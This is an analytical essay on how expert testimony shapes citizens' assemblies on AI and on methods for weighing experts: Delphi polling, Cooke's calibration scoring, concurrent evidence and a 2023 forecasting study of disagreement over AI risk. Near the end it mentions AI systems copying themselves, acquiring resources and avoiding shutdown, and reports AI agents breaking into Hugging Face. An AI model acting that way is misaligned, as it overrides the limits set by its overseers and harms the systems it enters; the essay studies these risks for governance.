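Newig's *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* reviews 92 empirical studies and finds substantial evidence that experts influence what assemblies discuss and recommend. Newig doesn't consider this a problem in itself, and rightly, since there would be no point in inviting experts who never changed anyone's mind. The influence becomes excessive when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or the selection of experts is opaque or one-sided. Members interpret expert claims critically and judge for themselves when they have plenty of time, competing experts, neutral facilitators and protection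 for their autonomy.

Only the abstract of Newig's paper is public. The abstract doesn't report how many of the 92 studies support each conclusion or how strong they are, so his conditions are better treated as a checklist than as measured effects. They help reconcile the Finnish result with the critics' worries, because the Finnish event was short but had competing experts, and its members wrote the questions. AI is a highly technical subject, so an AI assembly starts with one of Newig's risk factors and should avoid adding many others.

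Framing can begin with the question a convener asks. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), Petit and Oleart sat in on a 2023 European Commission panel of 150 citizens on virtual worlds, the simulated environments that companies such as Meta were then promoting. The Commission asked which principles should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left little room to ask whether Europe should be developing them at all.

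Most of the experts were Commission staff, followed by academics, then company representatives and consultants. Petit and Oleart say that the organisers explained little about the experts' possible conflicts of interest. At one session the organisers played a promotional video from the carmaker Renault about its use of virtual worlds, with no critical view alongside it. Experts answered members' early questions in a short session shared with a comedy improvisation troupe. During the final working group, one participant was still asking what the metaverse was.

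The panel produced 23 recommendations. Only one mentioned penalties for companies, and only one mentioned binding legislation. Petit and Oleart call this citizenwashing, meaning the use of citizens to make a policy look democratic when nobody is seriously considering their input. They have good evidence that the organisers limited the discussion. It is less clear that this caused the mild recommendations, because there was no second panel with a different question or different speakers to compare it with, and some citizens may have wanted Europe to invest.

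Conveners rarely explain how they chose the expert witnesses. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts, Salamon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the public reports of 23 citizens' assemblies, panels and juries on climate change held in the UK since 2019. All 23 reports gave some demographic information about the citizens. None gave demographic information about the witnesses, set a target for their diversity or explained in detail how the organisers chose them.

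When information is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the witnesses were a narrow group. They also can't tell whether a critic declined an invitation or never got one because of prejudice. The second case would be Fricker's pre-emptive injustice. The researchers point out that stereotypes about competence can lead organisers to overlook people. Organisers could easily publish a list of everyone they invited, with the reasons any of them declined.

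Letting citizens choose their own experts may also make an assembly more convincing to everyone else. *The Experts the People Want*, by Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik, describes a test of this using the 2025 Dutch climate assembly, whose members decided as far as possible which experts to invite. The researchers told half of the people in a survey that the members had chosen the experts, and told the other half only that experts had informed the members. The public abstract gives no results. Even a clear result would show only whether the public trusts the information more, not whether the members chose better experts, since a panel could gain trust by inviting popular but mistaken ones.

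### Assemblies on AI

Citizens' assemblies on AI have been few and small. The table compares three. A fourth, in Ireland, dealt only with healthcare. From September to December 2024, an organisation that brings together patient groups, scientists and industry convened 24 people, who called for strong legislation and regulation of AI in the health sector (*Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, The Irish Times, 2025).

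| | People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | Belgian citizen panel, 2024 | French-speaking Swiss assembly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | Connected by Data, an advocacy group | Belgian foreign ministry | A university AI centre |
| Members | 12 planned | 60 | 40 |
| Length | About a week | Six days | Four days |
| Speakers | Industry, academic and civil-society speakers at a public event | Academics, companies and officials | Academics, a technology-policy group and two members of parliament |
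| Main requests | A global governing body for AI, among others | Nine messages on jobs, monopolies, deepfakes and other subjects | A federal AI office, research funding, labels for human work and action on cybercrime |
| Government's part | None in convening it | Feedback at a ceremony | None reported |

The British panel met during the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but the government had not commissioned it. Computer Weekly reported that Connected by Data organised the panel partly in response to the summit's narrow focus. According to *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), a notice from HVM, the company that ran the discussions, members would attend the AI Fringe, a separate series of events held alongside the summit. These events brought together industry, civil society and academia, and covered more than the advanced models that the summit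 focused on.

Members of the People's Panel on AI heard company speakers as part of an audience, and the companies hadn't come specifically to answer them. The panel's first recommendation was for a global governing body for AI (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). The panel had about a dozen members and no official role, so it was more a demonstration of the method than a source of advice that ministers had to respond to.

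Belgium's panel is the clearest example of a government-commissioned assembly on AI. The foreign ministry organised it during Belgium's 2024 EU Council presidency and posted 16,200 invitations to find 60 members. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), which the Belgian presidency published, reports that members tried 15 AI applications, then drew up their own questions and themes. Speakers from universities, companies and government responded to those themes. On the last weekend, experts also commented on the members' draft. This could have improved its accuracy, but it also gave the experts a chance to influence the final wording.

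Petit and Oleart, who also watched this panel, report that most of the experts described AI's potential positively, except on a few subjects such as deepfakes. Deepfakes then became the subject of one of the nine key messages. This may not be due to the experts' influence, since people worry about deepfakes without hearing from experts. In the survey that preceded the Swiss assembly, 77% of respondents were very concerned about telling real information from AI-generated content.

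The other messages only partly fit the idea that the panel served the interests of big technology companies. Members wrote that AI monopolies give too much power to a few companies, and they named OpenAI as an example. They also suggested a tax on robots. But they wanted Europe to invest more in AI, which was already EU policy.

Their text also repeats a number without its caveat. In the chapter on work, members wrote that 7% of jobs would probably disappear, crediting the International Monetary Fund, and added that specialists couldn't yet forecast this accurately. The chapter on the economy gives the same 7% as an estimate of job losses that Europe must absorb, without the warning.

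Members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on a scale of one to five during the Belgian panel, and their concern about its development fell. The organisers took this as a sign that panels change people. But they surveyed no comparison group, and the news or the speakers' optimism may have contributed. The Finnish researchers surveyed people outside their event for this reason, and found that the worsening pandemic had probably raised support for restrictions generally. Swiss members also ended their assembly with a more favourable view of AI. Conveners should expect such shifts when their experts mostly present benefits, so the shifts are weak evidence that informed citizens worry less.

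The Belgian report handled dissent better than most expert reports on AI. Members voted on each message, and the report explains why some of them objected or abstained. One questioned whether the "polluter pays" principle would work for AI, because it is unclear whether the polluter is the user or the developer. Another agreed with the content but abstained because he felt unable to contribute much to the debate. The UN panel's notice that members need not endorse every point is much less informative.

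The Belgian foreign ministry said that the citizens' vision would inspire the European Commission and the Belgian government. Officials, companies and civil-society groups gave feedback at a ceremony in May 2024. The panel couldn't have influenced the main terms of the EU's AI Act, because negotiators had agreed on them two months before it first met. It aimed to inform the EU's broader priorities for 2024 to 2029, a goal so general that it would be hard to tell whether a particular claim had made a difference.

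The Swiss assembly took place over two weekends in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL's AI centre organised it with the University of Geneva, and the Swiss association Demoscan designed and ran the discussions. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of the 734 who completed a survey, 177 were willing to attend, and the organisers drew 40 of these.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) names the main speakers. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, gave the introduction on the first day and spoke again on the second. Members also heard from Olga Baranova of CH++, a group that promotes technological expertise in politics, and from two members of parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens. The report doesn't name any company speaker, so members avoided slick corporate presentations but couldn't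 question anyone from the industry about its systems.

The report says that members produced 20 proposals, although its English version lists 19. In one, members asked for sustained funding for AI research and gave as examples EPFL and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped to build. The AI centre had paid for the assembly, together with a foundation, and had supplied the main expert, Salathé, which makes him an interested witness. He may have said nothing in favour of his own university, and people who had just spent four days there might have thought of it anyway. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which suggests that they didn't notice any bias, but members can't easily notice what an introductory talk leaves out.

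The Swiss proposals covered cybersecurity. In a survey before the assembly, 81% of respondents were very concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, and members later asked for a federal task force to fight AI-assisted cybercrime. The engineer's claim about the power grid would have been relevant to that proposal. The survey also found that 63% were very concerned about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. No proposal deals with that directly, but the members' preamble calls for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. This still goes further on loss of control than the American state committees did.

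The proposals contain few specific safety measures. This might be because the experts steered members towards other subjects, because members preferred to discuss jobs and education, or because "control AI" is hard to turn into a proposal in one day. Members had only the fourth day to draft, debate and approve all the proposals. If the organisers had published the experts' talks and a record of the themes that members dropped, readers could have ruled out some of these explanations.

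No government seems to have held its own citizens' assembly on AI in 2026, though several bodies have asked for one. So far, the people asking have mostly been professionals. Ireland, which has used assemblies on subjects such as abortion, is the most likely candidate. In December 2025 its parliamentary committee on AI called for an assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology, RTÉ reported. The committee repeated the recommendation six months later, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the UK, the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly. The recommendation came from a one-day meeting, which GAIL, an AI laboratory at the University of Edinburgh, describes as a stakeholder assembly of 99 people from government, the health service and other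 organisations.

### Should citizens judge facts or acceptable risk?

One response to the worry that experts will dominate is to give citizens only the questions that experts have no special authority to answer. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should decide the aims of policy, while experts work out how to achieve them and what the consequences would be.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information too dangerous to share widely. For emergencies, which fall between the two, Xiyue suggests that an assembly should set limits on officials'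 powers in advance, and that officials should then act quickly within them.

The Belgian organisers did something like this when they excluded explanations of how AI works, reasoning that citizens' expertise is "social and human, not technological". But one member thought the panel lacked the information to say anything complete about the economy, and others asked politicians to explain more. Members can consider the substation test without knowing how a neural network works, but they need to know the test's limits. Otherwise they would be judging a much more frightening claim than the test supports.

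In their study of the wind-farm juries, Roberts and colleagues object to Christiano's division because it would give experts a lot of power that citizens hadn't agreed to. They cite John Parkinson's point that citizens are rightly concerned about means as well as ends. They also draw on Mark Brown, who argues that on controversial and uncertain subjects such as genetic engineering, evidence and values are so mixed that the public should help assess both.

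Brown's point applies to much of the dispute over AI risk. An executive who calls a risk "low" is stating a probability and implying that it is small enough to accept. How much evidence a government should demand before acting depends partly on whether it would be worse to pay for defences against an attack that never comes or to suffer a blackout that a modest expense would have prevented. Citizens are as entitled as any engineer to make that comparison.

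Still, Xiyue seems right that an assembly's vote on a purely technical question would add little. If forty citizens voted that the replica's control network resembled a real one, the vote would mostly reflect which engineer they found more convincing. Citizens should be able to question technical claims, and refuse to rely on any that nobody will explain, without having to decide whether the claims are true. In the substation case, they could ask the company why it didn't test a defended network, and recommend that the regulator require such a test before accepting the company's reassurance.

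Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a much more ambitious assembly that would represent all of humanity and be independent of governments and AI companies. She thinks it could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. How fast to develop AI is largely a question of acceptable risk, so it suits an assembly. But independent evidence would be harder to get than independent members. Without the power to obtain test results, the assembly would have to choose a speed based on what the companies had decided to publish.

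Members would also need some estimate of how large the risk is. If one expert puts the chance of losing control of AI at one in a thousand and another puts it at one in ten, members can discuss what level of risk they would accept, but they can't tell whether the present risk exceeds that level.

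## Polling experts separately and scoring their judgement

When two experts disagree that widely about a risk, a convener can question them separately instead of bringing them together to argue, so that neither hears the other before answering. She can also check how accurate each tends to be by asking questions whose answers she knows.

### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to forecast how technology would affect warfare. Suppose a ministry uses it to estimate the chance that, within five years, an attacker with no security training will use AI to black out a city. It sends the question to twenty experts, and each returns a probability and some reasons without talking to the others. The organisers then send everyone a summary, usually the median, the spread and some unsigned comments, often along with the expert's own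 last answer. Each expert can keep or change that answer. Two or three rounds are usually enough.

The organisers choose what feedback to share. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, some share every comment, while others share only comments from people whose ratings were unusually high or low. Sharing only these comments gives minority views more attention than they would get in most meetings, but it hides the reasons for the majority's answer.

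*The COMET Handbook*, a guide for medical researchers, favours anonymity because it stops dominant individuals from swaying the group. An expert who reads the comment "the replica had no defenders" doesn't know whether a chief executive or a graduate student wrote it, so she has to judge the point itself. In Delphi, as in simultaneous voting, nobody speaks first, but Delphi also hides who made which argument. This protects witnesses from prejudice about who they are and stops famous executives from gaining credibility through fame.

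It also hides each writer's interests, which a panel needs to know when deciding how much weight to give a reassurance. Organisers could label each comment with the writer's type of employer, but this would identify a company employee if only one took part.

The Delphi study *Identification of pain indicators for infants at risk for neurological impairment* acknowledges that seeing the group's answers may also lead people to conform. Five experts might start at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, then give 7%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 15% after feedback. The median is still 10%, but a minister who sees only the final round will think the experts are much surer than they were. The change is progress if a good argument persuaded the expert who started at 60%, but if she just didn't want to be the odd one out, the ministry has lost a warning. Publishing the first-round answers alongside the final ones would at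 least show how much people moved.

### What 272 experts said about AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method to compare 24 AI risks. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, who needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk they claimed to know about, experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

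The table shows the five risks they judged most severe over the next five years. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new AI safeguards. The last column assumes pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards.

| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
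| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are so close that their order means little. More strikingly, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. But "catastrophe" here includes financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They note that an earlier forecasting tournament, which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, produced estimates for 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%.

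The engineer's warning about the power grid would belong under weapons and cyberattacks, a category that runs from national autonomous weapons programmes to lone amateurs. The severity scale lists a city-wide power cut as "minor" and several countries without power as "catastrophic". So a panel can't tell from the 21% what the experts think of the risk of amateurs attacking substations.

The experts agreed most about who is exposed to harm and who should prevent it. They rated users and the wider public as most vulnerable, and gave most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments. The researchers counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and enough experts chose the median. By this standard, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with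 a median of "moderately vulnerable".

The researchers report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is. The mean estimate of 21% doesn't show this, because it could come from everybody saying 21% or from a fifth of the experts being nearly certain and the rest saying close to zero. When all the experts picked their top three concerns, no more than 27% chose any one risk.

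The written comments suggest that at least some experts were listening to each other. One wrote, "after further reflection, I am changing my rating to highly responsible". Another disputed the view that bias comes from developers' choices of data, and compared holding developers responsible for misuse to blaming knife makers for stabbings. The published comments are selected excerpts and the main results are final ratings, so it's hard to judge how much of the agreement came from arguments like these.

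Who took part also matters. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 completed the survey. The other respondents presumably came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form, and people worried about AI are probably more likely to nominate themselves. Only nine people said they worked for a frontier AI company, about 4% of those who gave an employer. About 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America, and two people were in Africa.

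Experts also rated only risks in their own areas. Thirty-four people rated environmental harm, one of five risks given more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with safeguards. Specialists know more about the risks they study, but many also chose their specialism because they were worried. If a government used the 24 estimates to divide a budget, it would partly be comparing how worried different groups of specialists are.

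### Cooke's classical model

Delphi gives every expert's answer equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field. The organisers already know the answers to these questions or soon will. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the model as a key decision-support procedure during the 1995–2018 eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

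The experts give ranges instead of single answers. Suppose a government lab is about to let 40 volunteers attack a copy of the substation network and asks the experts how many will get in. One expert might say there is a 5% chance that 2 or fewer will, a 50% chance that 8 or fewer will, and a 95% chance that 20 or fewer will. The numbers 2, 8 and 20 are her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, and they divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she judges her own uncertainty well, the true answer should fall in those intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Over 20 questions, the ideal spread is 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers.

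Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the distance from that ideal as

R = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

Here N is the number of questions, s₁ to s₄ are the proportions of true answers that fell in each interval, and p₁ to p₄ are the ideal proportions (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get an R at least this large. For a reasonable number of questions, such an expert's R approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, so anyone can look up the probability.

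An expert whose four intervals contain 2, 8, 8 and 2 of the true answers has proportions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The two outer intervals contribute 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.139, and the two inner ones 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.094. The sum is 0.044, and multiplying the unrounded sum by 40 gives R = 1.78. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly 62% of the time, so the score is 0.62. The table shows the same calculation for other experts.

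| True answers in the four intervals | Outside the expert's 90% range | R | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 of 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0 of 20 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 of 20 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 of 20 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 of 20 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

The formula penalizes ranges that are too wide, as in the second row, but it penalizes overconfidence much more. The expert in the last row claimed to be 90% sure each time and was wrong half the time.

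Cooke also gives each expert an information score, which is higher when the ranges are narrower, because an expert who answers "between 0 and 40" every time isn't much help. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score. In practice, calibration affects the weights much more than information does. If the 5, 5, 5, 5 expert had twice the information score of the 2, 8, 8, 2 expert, she would still get less than a two-thousandth of the other's weight.

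Scoring experts on test questions ignores rank. *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* reports that of nine participants who answered 14 test questions, only two were well calibrated. Both were surgical residents (doctors still training as surgeons), and together they received 93% of the weight. On an AI panel scored this way, the best-calibrated member might be a junior engineer.

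### Does weighting beat a simple average?

Experts differ in calibration. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate. This doesn't show that weights calculated from a dozen test questions improve the group's answer, which researchers have debated for nearly two decades.

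In early comparisons, Cooke's weights beat equal weights, but the tests used the same questions and scoring formula that had set his weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this may have automatically favoured his method. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued that unequal weights are unlikely to help much because expertise is hard to measure reliably. Cooke (2015), in a paper of the same title, replied that their critique had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform.

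A fairer test uses some questions to set the weights and others to score them. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, object that testing the weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert puts the chance of heads at 80%, another puts it at 20%, and the coin lands heads five times and tails five times. They did equally badly, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the first expert looks four times as good, and the combined chance of heads rises to 68%. The weighted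 forecast then does badly on the removed tail. The objection is reasonable, but the example also shows how much a single question can change the weights.

Colson and Cooke instead set weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two were equally good. This comparison still used Cooke's score, which combines calibration and information. Equal weights were better calibrated on the new questions, but Cooke's weights won overall because their ranges were much narrower, with roughly double the information score.

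The World Health Organization found the same trade-off when it asked experts where foodborne disease comes from. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports that performance weights had the better combined score in 62% of cases, but equal weights were slightly better calibrated. The much narrower ranges from performance weights are probably worth a small loss of calibration for most decisions, but I'm less sure a ministry should accept that loss when planning for a catastrophe, because it most needs to get the top of the range right.

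### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Some of AI researchers' short-term forecasts can now be checked. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of its 172 questions. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened in AI.

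| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and specialists both expected much slower AI progress than occurred, though the specialists were closer. That isn't enough reason for governments to favour specialists, because they did worse than superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Specialists may expect their own field to move fast, which makes their forecasts more accurate when it does. Across all 38 questions,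 the two groups were about equally accurate.

The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. This supports polling many people, who don't have to agree. But the median was no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the existing trend, so a panel should probably ask for the trend line before asking for opinions.

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. Its *Wave 2* (2025) covered 277 experts (57 of them industry professionals), 58 superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public.

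More recent forecasts have also been too cautious. In April and May 2026 the panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR found that a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. By then superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts did, with AI managing eight-hour tasks by 2028 rather than 2030.

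These records give a panel some reason to distrust reassurances that assume AI will improve slowly. They are much weaker evidence about harm, because someone can correctly predict that a model will be able to find flaws in control software and still be wrong about whether anyone will use it to cause a blackout.

### Scoring experts on unprecedented harm

A convener who wanted to use Cooke's model for AI risk would need test questions that track skill at judging rare disasters. The most direct evidence on whether short-term questions do this comes from the 2022 tournament, and it is discouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so scoring people would not have settled the dispute. But the tournament had only 38 such questions, many of them unrelated to AI, and could have missed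 a modest link.

Experts' errors on AI test questions also tend to be linked. Anyone who underestimated AI in 2022 probably missed all four questions in the table above because of one mistake, but Cooke's formula would count four mistakes. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated this problem with 20 linked questions. The formula scored about a quarter of well-calibrated generalists below 0.05, when it should have scored only about one in twenty that low. A corrected formula reduced this to about 9%. According to the paper, the original formula still tends to mark down the right people when the bad forecasters are clearly worse.

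In the same simulations, nearly all the weight went to one or two of the eight experts. A volcano observatory might accept that, but a government that had invited companies, critics and academics would have trouble explaining why its estimate came almost entirely from two people, especially if both worked for the same company.

Experts with a stake in the result pose a further problem. Cooke designed his scores so that, in the long run, experts do best by stating what they really believe, but the scores apply only to the test questions. An executive could answer those honestly, earn a large weight, and then shade his answer about his own company's model. A critic who wants a ban could do the same. The organisers can't score such answers until the harm happens or doesn't. Publishing the equally weighted result next to the performance-weighted one would help, because readers who saw a large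 gap could check which experts caused it.

The convener's choice of people can matter more than any formula. In the 2022 tournament, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-term threats, above all from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely changed either group's forecasts. A ministry that polled only the specialists would have got a higher estimate of the risk than one that polled only the superforecasters, and more rounds of feedback probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

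Experts' answers also depend on how questions are worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys on AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had a framing problem when it described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would eventually say that each description fitted best. The institute first reported the answers as if they were the chances of each scenario, then corrected its report after readers objected. The two can differ a lot, since someone certain that progress will be slow might still expect 30% of the panel to call it moderate. *A major flaw* (2025) also argues that even the "slow" scenario described something close to human-level AI, so respondents who expected less had no suitable option.

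A ministry could catch some of these mistakes by having a company engineer and a critic read the draft questions before anyone answers them. If both agree that the phrases "an attacker with no security training" and "black out a city" are clear enough to check later, the experts will at least be answering the same question.

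## Examining rival experts on the same evidence

A company engineer and a critic who can agree on the wording of a question could also go through the evidence together. Polling keeps experts apart so that none can sway the others, but then nobody has to answer an objection. Some courts instead make rival experts answer the same questions in each other's presence.

### Concurrent evidence in Australian courts

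In an ordinary trial, each side calls its own expert and the other side's lawyer tries to discredit them. The experts may testify days apart and never speak to each other. When Ian Freckelton, Prasuna Reddy and Hugh Selby surveyed Australian judges in the late 1990s, bias was among the judges' main complaints about expert witnesses.

Many Australian courts and tribunals use a procedure called concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing". The experts first write separate reports, then meet, usually without lawyers, and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. The New South Wales code of conduct forbids experts from following instructions to avoid agreement. At the trial, the experts take the oath together and sit side by side while the judge goes through the disputed points. Each expert answers, comments on the others' answers and can question them directly. The lawyers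 can still cross-examine.

Much of the benefit probably comes from the joint statement. If the engineer who left her AI company had to write one with an engineer who still works there, they would soon agree that three volunteers got into the replica substation and that nobody was defending it. The hearing could then focus on whether the result applies to a real substation. The two groups of witnesses before the New York City Council had no such exchange.

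People who have used the procedure mostly like it. In a 2005 evaluation by Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, members generally found conflicting evidence easier to compare, and hearings usually took no longer. In England, Hazel Genn studied a pilot that began in Manchester in 2010 and heard similar praise from judges, lawyers and experts, although few of the cases reached trial. Neither study randomly assigned cases to the old and new procedures, and neither could measure whether decisions became more accurate. The legal scholar Gary Edmond has argued that Australian judges adopted the reform with an idealised picture of how scientists behave and little independent testing.

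One worry is that the more confident speaker wins. An executive used to conference stages may talk over a cautious researcher, both at the hearing and in the private meeting beforehand. Judges can limit this by controlling who speaks, and they can go back to the written statement.

In a 2007 experiment, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues described two witnesses to mock jurors, one certain about everything and one who admitted doubt about a detail. The jurors found the certain witness more credible until they learned that both had got that detail wrong, and then they preferred the one who had admitted doubt. This suggests that joint questioning may hurt an overconfident speaker, but only if someone in the room can show that the speaker is wrong.

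### Arthur Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967, Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed in *Science* that government adopt something like a trial. Officials would separate the factual part of a dispute from the political part, give the roles of advocate and judge to different people, and publish the judges' findings.

By 1976 a task force advising the White House had turned this into a plan for an experiment. A case manager for each side would list the factual claims that side relied on, and the opposing manager would accept or challenge each one. The managers would then cross-examine each other's evidence on the challenged claims before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute. The panel would state what was known and how uncertain it was, without recommending a policy.

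Scientists, officials and critics debated the plan at a conference in Leesburg, Virginia, that September, but no federal agency established the court. Minnesota came closest in 1977, when Governor Rudy Perpich offered one to farmers fighting a high-voltage power line. The farmers wanted to debate the need for the line as well as its health effects, and the two sides never agreed on terms. Kantrowitz later organised smaller exercises at Dartmouth College, including one on missile defence.

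Critics in the 1970s doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so cleanly, and feared that the public would treat the court's verdict as final. The farmers' position suggests a more practical obstacle. A court that rules only on health effects can help the builders by making everything else look settled, so people who mainly object to something else have little reason to take part. Critics of AI companies who care most about jobs or the concentration of power might refuse a hearing on the substation test for the same reason. Citizens could consider those questions separately, and a convener should probably say so before inviting anyone.

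The list of claims that each side accepts or challenges is still worth copying, because a minister can learn from it which claims both sides accept, even without a hearing or a verdict.

### When people worried about AI met people who weren't

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute applied joint examination to AI risk. It recruited 22 people, half of them worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and half sceptical. The worried group were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read each other's arguments, held discussions and made forecasts. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

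| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.1% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The first gap hardly closed. Under the rule for turning testimony into a number, a sceptic who moves from 0.12% to 20% needs evidence about 200 times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Four disinterested experts, each four times more likely to say "serious" when the risk is serious than when it isn't, would be just enough (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256), provided they had reached their views separately. Eight weeks of arguments that both groups had mostly heard before fall well short of that much evidence.

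The last row is more encouraging because the groups were close on "severe harm" over a thousand years. That term covers extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. So part of the dispute was about speed and which outcomes count as a catastrophe. A panel that asked only about extinction by 2100 would have missed this.

The researchers found little sign that the groups disagreed because they hadn't engaged or had misunderstood one another. Different expectations for the next few years explained only a little of the gap, and different long-run expectations and basic outlooks explained more. The sceptics started from the view that drastic change is rare and that claims of it need strong evidence, while the worried group thought that building something more capable than people was reason enough for concern.

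The institute also asked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which bears on part of that question, but the institute doesn't seem to have resurveyed the same 22 people to see whether this changed their views. Its later panel surveys a much larger group and doesn't pair opponents.

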